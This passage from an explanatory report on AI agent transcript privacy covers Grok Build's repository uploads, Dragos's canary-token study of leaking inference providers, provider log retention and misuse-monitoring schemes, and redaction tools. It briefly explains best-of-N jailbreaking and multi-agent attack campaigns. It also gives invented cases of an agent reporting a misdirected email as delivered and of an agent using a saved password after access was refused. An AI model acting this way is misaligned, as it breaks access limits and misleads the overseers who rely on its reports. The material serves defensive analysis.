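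The Hacker News (2026) reports that cereblab retested six times after the server change and captured no storage uploads. But a separate analysis of a later version found the upload code still in the program, so xAI could have turned it back on remotely. That possibility is the main reason to repeat a traffic test even when nobody has installed anything new.

xAI's statement, which Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes at length, was that "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." That is hard to square with the test of "Improve the model", unless the company meant a different control, such as the local option. The statement also acknowledged that xAI had retained data by default in the early beta, except for customers with zero data retention. It said xAI had ended that default on 12 July and was deleting the coding data it had kept. Musk promised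 that all user data uploaded up to then would be "completely and utterly deleted".

The company then published Grok Build's source code. Willison found remnants of the upload code, including a function that now only returned an error. Outsiders can read the published code to check the program on a user's machine, but they can't use it to confirm that xAI deleted the data from its servers. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) lists what remained unclear, including how many users the uploads affected, how long xAI had stored the data, whether anybody had opened it and how customers could verify the deletion. Neither Willison nor The Hacker News had seen an explanation of why the tool uploaded whole repositories.

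The captures prove that data left the machine and that xAI's servers accepted it. They don't show that xAI trained on the code or that its staff read it, and cereblab claims neither. The upload was also not normal for coding agents at the time. In the same researcher's comparison, Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini agent sent none while idle, though a usage limit cut short its test on a realistic task.

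### Theft further down the chain

A proxy on the developer's machine records only the first hop. It could show Pye that Junie's prompts went to JetBrains, but not what any company did with them afterwards. A tester can investigate that by planting bait that raises an alarm when somebody uses it.

Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the security company Dragos put canary tokens, which are pieces of traceable bait, into two million AI prompts and found three breached providers, stolen prompts and zero-data-retention settings that had been ignored. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, explains that the prompts went to widely used AI services between July and November 2026, and that the bait included cloud keys, web addresses, hostnames and passwords that existed nowhere else. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article on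 the site anoni.net, adds that the cloud keys were fake Amazon credentials tied to an empty account. Each key was unique to one prompt, so a login attempt showed which prompt somebody had read.

Many of the problems involved companies that sit between the customer and the model's developer. Inference providers run models, often ones that other companies made. Aggregators such as OpenRouter take a customer's request and forward it to one of many inference providers. A request may pass through several companies this way, and each can read the whole prompt and response. The article's fuller Chinese edition, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), describes several kinds of leak:

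- Attackers had broken into at least three inference providers. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, although the earliest break-in dated from mid-July. At one provider, the attackers took every request the researchers sent during several short periods, and somebody tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention.
- On some resale marketplaces, the cheapest seller handles each request and can simply switch on logging. The sellers that Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried the bait logins on the researchers' test servers.
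- A Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its model. They did the same to about two-thirds of the requests marked for zero retention or no data collection.

Dragos did not name the laboratory. But the Chinese developer MiniMax said, in response to OpenRouter's announcement, that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including some marked for zero retention. The system logged the addresses and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax found no other disclosure to third parties in the requests it examined, and it turned the system off on the affected routes. Because this leak came from a monitor, the monitor belongs on the bank's map, along with everything it records or looks up.

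OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew its zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model). OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) notes that some of the 125 withdrawals were precautionary and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* that one of the providers, Together, disclosed a leak of prompts in June and July 2026.

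The evidence about the largest laboratories is thin. Dragos recorded some large US providers fetching a web address again after the request that contained it. An automated security scan could explain this, so it isn't evidence of theft, but it does mean that some system kept the address or passed it on. Dragos did not name the three breached providers, and its results neither implicate nor clear Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Sending requests directly to the company that runs the model removes the intermediaries. Dragos considers this the least exposed way to use a hosted model, but warns that a breach or a data-sharing agreement could still leak the text.

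The method also misses a thief who copies the bank's fraud checks and just reads them, because bait only detects someone who tries a key or opens a link. The study is therefore strong evidence of harm from exposed credentials, but it provides little evidence of how often people steal source code or customer records. The bank could still plant a few fake keys in its repositories and treat any attempt to use one as an incident.

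### When a court wants the record

An outsider can also obtain a stored transcript lawfully. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and the newspaper's lawyers sought ChatGPT conversations as evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary customers of OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention.

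OpenAI's general duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already preserved. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Later rulings may have changed what OpenAI must produce, so a lawyer drafting a contract around this case should check the docket.

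The bank wasn't a party to that dispute, but if its agents had used OpenAI's models through an ordinary API account, the preservation order would have overridden the deletion date in its contract. The exemption for zero-retention customers mattered because a provider can't hand over text it never stored. Removing identifying details would have only partly protected the bank, because it can hide a customer's name but would leave in a description of how the bank detects fraud, which identifies nobody.

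### Ranking data by harm

The bank can rank each kind of material by asking how much damage a hostile reader could do before the bank found out, and how much harm would remain after the bank had done everything it could to repair the leak. The rank is the higher of the two answers, because a low answer to one doesn't cancel a high answer to the other.

| Material | Damage before the bank finds out | Harm that remains | Usual rank |
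|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | High: a reader can log in and reach whatever the account can reach | Low once the bank replaces them, if nobody has used them | High |
| Personal data | Medium: a reader can attempt fraud or write convincing scam messages | High: customers can't change their payment history | High |
| Privileged material | Medium: an opponent can learn the bank's legal position | High: the opponent can't unlearn it, and the bank may lose its legal protection | High |
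| Source code | Low for most code, high for fraud checks or a flaw that is still live | Usually low: a competitor may copy it, but the bank can fix the flaw and change the checks | Low to high, depending on the code |

These ranks are judgements, and the details can change them. A password that expires within the hour, or that opens only a test database, ranks low. A password that opens a live system ranks high even if the bank could replace it in minutes, because the three breached providers didn't know about the thefts and couldn't have warned anyone to replace it. A lawyer needs to rank privileged material (confidential communications with lawyers that a court would not normally force a party to reveal), because jurisdictions differ on when sharing it with an outside company forfeits the protection.

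A transcript ranks as high as the most harmful thing in it. The transcript of the standing-order run would rank high even without the password, because it contains the forty customers' rows. If the agent had used a test database of invented customers and a password that worked only there, the bank's main concerns would have been the pasted support complaint and the fraud checks near the bug.

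## Letting the model provider watch: retained logs and customer-held logs

If a provider deletes every transcript after answering the request, thieves can't steal it later and courcan't demand it, but the provider also can't compare it with later transcripts. Anthropic and OpenAI both argued in 2026 that they need such comparisons to police their strongest models. Much of the dispute since then has been about who should hold the logs.

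### Misuse that no single request shows

The simplest example is an attack on the model's own safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's refusals. Suppose that a filter stops 99.5% of these variants and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 gets through is:

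1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

Real variants resemble each other, so the true figure would probably be lower. But a filter that checks each prompt separately still gives a patient attacker many chances. A monitor that keeps the last hour of prompts could detect dozens of near-copies and suspend the account.

Theft of a customer's login is harder to spot, because a thief with the key that the bank's software uses to reach the model can send requests under the bank's name. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some of the misuse the company had seen involved stolen or misappropriated customer credentials, which are difficult to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. One request to scan a server for weaknesses could easily come from the bank's own security testers, but forty in one night, all aimed at other companies' servers, probably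 would not.

Larger campaigns can divide the work among several agents. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, in an operation against roughly 50 organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports a similar argument from OpenAI that conversations can each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyber attack.

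An agent can also go wrong across sessions without anyone misusing it. One session at the bank might end when the bank's controls refuse an agent access to a customer database. In the next session, another agent might get in with a password that the first agent had saved to a file. A reviewer with only the second transcript would see a successful login but not the earlier refusal.

These examples support keeping some record of past requests, but they don't all support keeping a bank's transcripts. Pogorelec does not report whose accounts the attackers used in the campaign against 50 organisations, and if they used their own, the bank's logs would not have helped. The stolen key is a better reason to keep them, because a thief who has it also gets whatever lighter scrutiny the bank has negotiated. Times, network addresses and the number of requests could reveal a stolen key without any text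 from the transcripts, though they would not show whether a burst of activity was an attack or an authorised security test.

### The ordinary terms and their exceptions

Under its current API terms, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts, responses, and data derived from them, such as safety classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Some features also store the data they need to work, which OpenAI calls application state, such as the earlier messages in a conversation that a program can resume later.

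Customers can apply for either of two stricter settings. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and responses out of the abuse logs, apart from rare cases involving images and files, but it doesn't stop features from storing application state. An ordinary request through OpenAI's Responses API, a common way to run agents, can still leave a copy of the response with OpenAI for at least 30 days. Zero data retention (ZDR) excludes the same content from the logs and also overrides any instruction to store responses from the main text services. Under either setting, the customer becomes responsible for making its users follow OpenAI's policies.

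ZDR has exceptions at both companies. Anthropic now calls its original version Legacy ZDR, and Anthropic's developer documentation lists what it leaves out.

| What falls outside ZDR | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Features that depend on storage | Stored conversations, uploaded files, batch jobs and the agents service, among others | Batch jobs (29 days), uploaded files, code-execution containers (up to 30 days) and most hosted agent sessions |
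| Flagged content | Images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review | Prompts and outputs from a session that automated safety systems flag, for up to two years |
| Data about the requests | Classifier results | Usage statistics from Claude Code, if the customer has turned on metrics logging |
| Outside tools | Whatever the tool's operator keeps | Whatever the tool's operator keeps |

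The entry for classifier results is based on OpenAI's terms, which exclude "customer content" from the logs and treat classifier results as metadata derived from that content. A label such as "possible malware" reveals much less than a source file, but it still records what the customer was doing.

The storage exception is the easiest to trigger by accident. Under Legacy ZDR, Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block features that ZDR doesn't cover. If a developer at the bank checked a year of standing orders as an overnight batch job, Anthropic would store the job for 29 days even though the bank has ZDR. Anthropic also enables ZDR separately for each organisation, so a new account for one of the bank's subsidiaries would start without it. The bank therefore needs to check which accounts and features its agents use, as well as what its contract promises.

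### How the 30-day rule became a dispute

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. *Covered Models* lists the models affected, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each as it released them. By default, Anthropic or the cloud host keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days, whichever platform the customer uses. The rule changed little for customers who already had standard retention, but those with ZDR had to accept retention or stay with older models.

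Anthropic offered several controls with the rule. Its staff cannot read retained conversations by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open one, and only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it. A tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires a copy. Eligible customers can also add their own encryption keys and receive a log of access to their data. A customer could turn on retention for just one workspace (a separate area within its account) and keep ZDR elsewhere. The bank could have used Fable 5 only in a workspace for code that never touches customer records.

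Regulated companies still objected. According to Anthropic, a company that adds another holder of sensitive data has to notify its own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and they wanted their own staff to review alerts. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* makes the broader claim that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and European data protection law. This is too broad as a statement of law, since many companies lawfully store personal data with suppliers.

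On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, the system described earlier that gives the company a safety signal instead of the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to start a wider rollout and release a technical white paper in September.

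Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. It developed the system with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 customers, and its discussions included every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Under EFS, the text used for monitoring can stay in the customer's own cloud account. In the announcement, Wells Fargo says, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

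Until EFS was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers temporary ZDR on the same models. This counts somewhat against its argument that effective detection requires stored data, since it served these customers for some months without storing theirs. However, Anthropic had chosen the customers, restricted them mainly to internal business uses, kept its real-time classifiers running, and could withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. The offer suggests that Anthropic thought the added risk was acceptable for a limited group over a limited time, but it does not show that the log was unnecessary.

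EFS was in public beta by 24 November, when *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported its launch. Amazon Bedrock is a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that offers models from several companies. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Bedrock customers eligible for EFS have temporary ZDR until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all their traffic with Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. AWS staff may review anything that its classifiers flag.

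The 30-day retention rule remains the default for these models, although CX Today's headline implied that Anthropic had dropped it. As The Stack noted, EFS still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. "Zero data retention" under EFS means that the customer stores the text instead of Anthropic, and the customer may hold more transcripts than before.

### How each system would handle a stolen key

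Suppose a thief copies the bank's model key from a developer's laptop and spends three days using it to run agents that look for weaknesses in other companies' servers. None of the requests is alarming enough for a real-time check to block it. With customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review all turned on, EFS would handle the case roughly as follows:

1. The thief's requests reach the model under the bank's name, and the model answers them.
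2. The prompts and outputs go into storage in the bank's own cloud account. The bank sets the encryption key, the access rules and the audit log.
3. Automated monitoring analyses a rolling window of traffic across sessions and accounts. It looks for signs of serious misuse, including work on offensive cyber or biological capabilities and the use of stolen credentials. Anthropic's announcement does not give the length of the window.
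4. The system creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The bank can collect it from its own storage or through an API, and can send it to the software that its security team uses for other alerts.
5. The bank's staff find the matching transcripts in their own store, see that no employee made the requests, and cancel the key.

Private Safety Processing begins similarly when the bank combines it with ZDR. The text stays in encrypted storage that the bank controls, and automated systems examine related interactions together. The bank receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives a safety signal it can use to decide whether to restrict or suspend the account. The bank's staff investigate using their own records. If they think OpenAI has made a mistake, they can appeal by sharing relevant information.

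| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text stays | With Anthropic, or with the cloud host on Bedrock and Google Cloud | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses this | In storage the customer controls |
| Who controls the key | The provider or host, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer, if it chooses this | The customer |
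| What the monitor reads | Retained prompts and outputs | A rolling window of prompts and outputs | Related prompts and outputs |
| What the provider's staff can read | Flagged text, if they are approved reviewers | No text, with fully automated review | No text, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
| Who receives the alert | The provider | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
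| Who investigates | The provider's approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, while OpenAI decides on enforcement |
| How an appeal works | Not described in the retention policy | Not described in the announcement | The customer may share evidence with OpenAI |

The phrase "if it chooses this" matters because Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. If a bank moved its logs to its own account but did not choose fully automated review, Anthropic's staff might still be able to review flagged text.

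Customers also lose some features under EFS. In its announcement, Anthropic promises no change to model behaviour, prices or rate limits, but according to its developer documentation, customers using EFS cannot submit new batch jobs or run sessions on Anthropic's hosted agent service. On the covered models, a customer-managed key also disables structured outputs, which force the model to answer in a set format. If the bank's software depends on any of these features, the bank has to change the software or keep that work under another arrangement. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud host bills the customer for storing and moving the logs.

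Different companies can also run the monitor. Pogorelec reports that on Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud host operates the safeguards and the whole data flow stays in its environment. If a bank already keeps its databases with one of these hosts, no new company would handle the text. Anthropic named Microsoft's service in the September announcement, but support for it was still pending in late November.

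### Similar names, different protection

OpenAI uses the name Private Safety Processing (PSP) for two arrangements that keep the text in different places. A third arrangement allows OpenAI staff to read some of the text.

| OpenAI's arrangement | What it keeps, and where | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR with PSP | Prompts and responses, in storage the customer controls | Automated systems, and the customer's own staff |
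| Private Retention with PSP | Customer content, in encrypted abuse logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages | Automated systems, and people only where the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation, which OpenAI may keep | Automated systems and OpenAI's reviewers |

OpenAI formerly called the second arrangement "Eyes Off", which is apt because OpenAI holds the text but promises not to look at it. Under the terms for its Decisions API, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests under this policy, so it need not keep everything. But the bank would again have transcripts on a provider's servers, where they could be subject to a court order.

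The customer doesn't always choose among the three. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for particular customers, after notifying them in writing. It can then apply Private Retention, or Safety Retention if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The two companies therefore differ less than they seemed to in August. Anthropic generally requires a log for its strongest models, while OpenAI generally offers ZDR but can make exceptions case by case.

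In its August preview, OpenAI described an option, then in development, to store the text while the customer controlled the encryption keys. The current terms describe the logs under Private Retention as encrypted but don't specify who controls the keys. They refer customers to the technical white paper for more on Private Retention and to a separate guide for setting up ZDR with PSP. A bank that receives notice of Private Retention should ask for written confirmation of who controls the keys before its agents send anything sensitive.

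### What customer-held logs and keys protect

A customer-held log protects the bank most against theft of old transcripts. With 10,000 runs a week, a provider that keeps everything for 30 days holds about 43,000 of the bank's transcripts. If the runs are spread evenly, about 60 happen each hour. A thief who broke into the provider's systems for one hour might get about 60 transcripts if the provider stored nothing, and about 43,000 if it kept the log and the thief could open all of it. Storing the log in the bank's account removes most of that difference, provided the thief can't use the monitor's access to read it there.

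That condition matters because the provider's software still has to read the text, both to run the model and to look for patterns in past requests. Dragos found that thieves had taken requests as the requests passed through inference providers, and neither a customer-held log nor a customer-managed key would have protected them. Anthropic says that under EFS only automated monitoring has provider-side access to conversations, and that nobody uses the text to train models or classifiers. These restrictions limit what the software and staff may do, but the bank can't fully verify them from outside.

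Customer-managed keys give the bank some evidence and a way to cut off access. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that the customer creates the key in its own cloud host's key-management service, and Anthropic uses it to encrypt certain stored data. The customer can replace the key or remove Anthropic's access to it, and Anthropic says every operation with the key appears in the customer's cloud audit log. If the log showed thousands of uses on a day when the bank's agents were idle, the bank could ask why and withdraw access in the meantime.

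The key protects stored data, so it doesn't help with text that the monitor has already decrypted. The audit log records that a program used the key, but not what the program did with the text afterwards. Withdrawing access to the key would presumably stop the monitoring too, and a provider that requires monitoring for its best models is unlikely to keep serving a customer that has switched it off. The bank should find out what would happen to its agents before an emergency forces it to withdraw access.

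The monitor also has to keep some data between checks. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without keeping some representation of it. That could be the customer's stored text, or notes and scores that the monitor has derived from it. A note that "this account has been testing a flaw in payment software" would itself be confidential at the bank. Customers should therefore ask where the monitor stores its working data and for how long.

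It is unclear whether Anthropic can keep flagged text under EFS. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text has moved to the customer's storage. But under a section of Anthropic's developer documentation on retention "regardless of arrangement", Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs from a flagged session for up to two years, even with ZDR, and the same documentation lists EFS as a ZDR arrangement. Anthropic may intend this exception only for older arrangements or for flags raised in real time, before the text has moved. Flagged sessions are the ones a customer is most likely to end up in a dispute about, so the bank's contract should specify whether Anthropic can keep copies of them.

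The log also creates a new risk inside the bank, because it gathers passwords, source code and customer records from thousands of runs in one place, including some that the bank might otherwise have deleted within a day. If the bank protects the log as well as it protects its live databases, keeping the log in-house is probably better than leaving it with a supplier, but the bank has to pay for that protection and decide who may open the files.

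### Who answers the alerts

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that regulated firms now have to staff the alert queue themselves. The workload depends on the number of alerts, which neither company gives in its announcement. The bank might get about one alert a week at the rate of OpenAI's internal monitoring, or about 109 at the 1% false positive rate assumed earlier. At 20 minutes each, 109 alerts would take 36 hours a week, nearly a full-time job. A provider's monitor that looks only for serious misuse should come closer to the lower figure, but the bank would be wise to count alerts during a trial before promising its regulator a response time.

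Many customers asked for this responsibility. Anthropic describes companies that wanted help with detection more than with review, and whose staff already have the training and clearance to see restricted material. A large bank also has a security team on duty at night. A small company with the same arrangement might have nobody to open a Saturday alert about a stolen key until Monday, which would give the thief two more days to use it. For such a company, a provider's trained reviewers could be worth the loss of confidentiality.

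Sending alerts to the customer also assumes that the customer is trustworthy. If a company's owners are planning an attack, the alert warns them that somebody has noticed. OpenAI can still act in that case because it receives the alert's category and severity. In its announcement, Anthropic said that flags go directly to the customer but did not specify whether it also receives some version of them. The developers vet who can use these arrangements, which reduces the risk, but vetting a company does little about a dishonest employee who can close the alerts.

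A provider that acts on a category and a severity can also misjudge an honest customer. Suppose the bank's security testers spend a week using an agent to attack a copy of its payment system. The monitor correctly reports high-severity offensive cyber activity, but OpenAI's staff can't read the instruction that authorised the test. They might suspend the account, which would also stop the bank's other agents. OpenAI says the bank can appeal and share clarifying information, but the bank might have to disclose details of its weakest systems to get its agents running again. It could reduce the risk by telling the provider about such tests beforehand and running them on a separate account.

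The bank's reviewer may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real attack as a test, and the provider then has no transcript to check the decision against. Gogia says the two companies disagreed in August about who holds the evidence, with Anthropic wanting enough content to investigate a case and OpenAI wanting the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep the alert. In Gogia's view, ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it. With EFS, Anthropic has largely moved to the same position.

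This affects how well the monitors can improve. A provider that reviews flagged transcripts finds out which alerts were wrong and can adjust its monitor. Under EFS, the customer finds this out, and the provider learns only what the customer reports. Neither the September announcement nor Pogorelec's account of the beta describes a way for customers to report back. The bank could tell the provider that an alert was false without sending any text from the transcript, and both would benefit.

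### How much the monitors catch

Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's September announcement gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. Both companies have a good argument that checks on single requests miss some attacks, but they have not shown in these documents how many more attacks their new systems catch, which is the benefit that is supposed to justify keeping the customer's log. CX Today quotes Anthropic's claim that EFS is "state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use", but the claim comes without a figure. The customers' statements in the announcement are almost entirely about who holds the data, and a bank can be satisfied with where its logs are kept without knowing whether the monitor works.

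Gogia considers the design entirely feasible, since security teams have worked from derived indicators for a generation. He thinks the hard part is verification. The provider could supply much of the missing evidence without exposing any customer. It could run synthetic attacks, each spread over many sessions and several accounts, and report how many it catches with real-time checks alone and how many with the log as well. It could also report how detection changes with how long logs are kept. If it caught nearly as many attacks with seven days of logs as with 30, customers could delete their logs about three weeks earlier.

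Even with a good result on those tests, the provider could miss problems that matter to the bank, because it is looking for different ones. EFS covers some agent misbehaviour, and Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to enter an internal database without permission. But the agent that fixed the standing orders had a valid password. If it had opened four thousand customers' records when it needed forty, the provider would have had little reason to treat that as serious misuse. Whether it was acceptable depends on the bank's own rules about customer data, so the bank would need a monitor that applies those rules.

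## Redacting or summarising the record before it is sent

If the bank hires an outside monitor to apply its rules about customer data, it can take some of that data out of the transcript first. A program on the bank's own machines removes, replaces or condenses the confidential parts, and the monitor reads the rest. But some of the confidential parts may also be the evidence, as in this invented run:

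1. A manager tells an agent to send the list of customers affected by the standing-order fault to Daniel Reed at the bank's auditors, and gives the address d.reed@hartley.example.
2. The agent queries the payments database with a command that contains the password. Forty rows come back, each with a name, an account number and an amount.
3. The agent saves the rows as a table.
4. It looks Reed up in an old contacts file and finds d.reed@hartley-files.example.
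5. It emails the table to that second address, which the bank has never approved, and reports that the auditors have it.

The agent's report would read the same if it had used the right address. A reviewer can detect the mistake only by comparing the two email addresses, which most privacy tools remove.

| Method, from lightest to heaviest | What the monitor receives about the email | What it can infer |
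|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching for keys and passwords | Both addresses and the whole table | The agent used an address that the manager didn't give it |
| A model that tags personal data | The same label in place of both addresses | The agent emailed a table to somebody, as instructed; the evidence of the breach has gone |
| Consistent placeholders | EMAIL_1 in the instruction and EMAIL_2 in the sending command | The addresses differ, but EMAIL_2 might still be an approved one |
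| Leaving out tool results | Both addresses and the database query, but no rows | The agent used the wrong address, but not where it found it or whether the email went out |
| Metadata only | The names and times of four tool calls | The agent queried a database and later sent an email, as it would have in a correct run |
| A summary or list of events | Whatever the summary's writer recorded | The breach, if the summary gives both addresses; nothing wrong, if it says "sent the table to the auditors" |

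### Patterns, tags and placeholders

Pattern matching searches for text with a known shape, such as the opening characters of a cloud provider's keys or the word "password" followed by an equals sign. Some scanners also measure how random a string looks, to tell a real key from a placeholder such as "your-key-here". *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) reports a scan of this kind over 230,935 agent sessions. People had pasted credentials into 1,059 of them, or 0.46%. At that rate, the bank would have about 46 such runs a week.

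A scanner detects only the patterns it is built to match. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a key that entered an agent's transcript through a tool result. A debugging command had listed the machine's running processes, and one line contained a cloud key embedded as a fallback value. Scanners that look for a particular vendor's keys or for a simple assignment can easily miss a key in that position.

A tagging model uses the surrounding words to decide what is private, then replaces it with a label that usually gives only a category. In OpenAI's example for its tagging model, an email from Maya Chen to Jordan becomes an email from one [PRIVATE_PERSON] to another. This may be enough for an archive, but a monitor often needs to know whether two mentions refer to the same person or address.

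The bank's program replaces each real value with its own placeholder wherever the value appears, and keeps a private table linking the two. The monitor can therefore still tell whether two values match. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a class of rules that compare an action with data from earlier in the run, including rules about external recipients, and many such rules require only this matching. The bank's program can also attach facts that the placeholder hides, such as "EMAIL_2: outside the bank, not on the approved list". The monitor can then flag the run without seeing either address.

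Placeholders can also protect text from the model provider. With SlotGuard, the model works with a token in place of the credential, and a trusted program on the user's side restores the real value when a command runs. Redacting only the monitor's copy would leave the credential on the provider's servers.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a tagging model that anyone can download and retrain. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* that the model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop. It accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once. The eight categories it tags are private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords and keys.

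The model reads the text in one pass and scores 33 possible labels for each token. One label means "not private". The other 32 are divided equally among eight categories, each with four labels that mark a token as the beginning, middle, end or whole of a private span. If "Maya" and "Chen" are one token each, the correct labels are "begins a name" and "ends a name". Choosing each token's label separately could produce an ending with no beginning, so a Viterbi decoder finds the valid sequence of labels with the best overall score. Users can adjust the decoder to redact more, which raises recall, or less, which raises precision.

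Results depend heavily on the kind of text. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested the filter on 32 benchmarks without retraining it. In the table, recall is the share of private text that the filter found, and precision is the share of the text it tagged that was private.

| Test | Recall | Precision | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic personal data | 98% | 94% | OpenAI |
| Credentials in code | 97% | 75% | OpenAI |
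| English customer support | 84% | 46% | Uppala |
| Synthetic medical questions | 82% | 32% | Uppala |
| English financial documents | 49% | 64% | Uppala |

OpenAI's figures count individual tokens, while Uppala counted a span only if the filter matched its exact boundaries, which is harder. Even so, the financial result should worry a bank. The filter recognised formatted items such as account numbers but missed details in running text, such as employers' names and descriptions of benefits. The filter still beat Presidio, Microsoft's widely used open-source tool, on all the personal-data tests Uppala ran on both. On a separate test of finding people's names in Arabic or Cyrillic script, the filter found almost none.

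The filter found far more sensitive values when the text just before them explained what they were. In OpenAI's tests on simple synthetic sentences, it found 71% of secrets with such a clue and 36% without one. For phone numbers, the figures were 92% and 32%. A database result has column headings only at the top, with rows of bare values below, so most rows resemble the examples without clues.

When a text defined a codeword as an account number and gave the number later, recall also fell as the gap between the two grew. De Bourcy and colleagues think the training data had too few such cases. The model's design also limits how far away a useful clue can be. In each of the eight layers, a token can draw on only the 128 tokens on either side, so it can use information from at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens away. In a long transcript, the line that explains a value may be much further away.

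OpenAI warns that the filter does not guarantee anonymity or legal compliance, and it recommends human review for sensitive legal, medical and financial work. A customer that wants to change what counts as private has to retrain the model, but this may not take much data. On one set of medical and legal questions, training on a tenth of the available examples raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.55 to 0.96. The bank would also want to reduce false tags, because the filter can mistake a harmless code, such as a file's fingerprint, for a secret. A monitor may need that code to check which version of a file the agent changed.

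### Leaving out tool results, or everything but metadata

The bank can also leave out whole parts of the transcript, which doesn't depend on a model recognising each private item. Grafana's *Data handling and privacy* describes three capture modes for the company's monitoring service when it connects to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex:

- The default, "metadata_only", sends the model's name, the number of tokens, the names of the tools and the timing. Prompts, tool calls and tool results stay on the customer's machine.
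- "no_tool_content" is the middle setting. Its name suggests that it sends the conversation without what passes through the tools. A customer should test whether that excludes the agent's commands as well as their results, because in the bank's run the wrong address is in a command.
- "full" sends the conversation and the tool content.

The cautious default applies only to these ready-made connections. If the bank built its own agent with Grafana's development kit, the kit would capture system prompts and messages unaltered. Grafana also offers AI judges that receive an agent's work and score it.

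Omitting tool results, as Claude Code's classifier does, works well for the bank's run because both addresses remain in the record. The bank would still need pattern matching to find the password in the query. Omitting tool results works less well when the evidence is in what the agent read. The old contacts file, for example, could help a reviewer decide whether the agent had made an innocent mistake or followed an address that somebody had planted there.

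Metadata can't show which address the agent used, but an unusual number of tool calls could prompt the bank's own staff to open the full transcript.

### Ledgers and summaries

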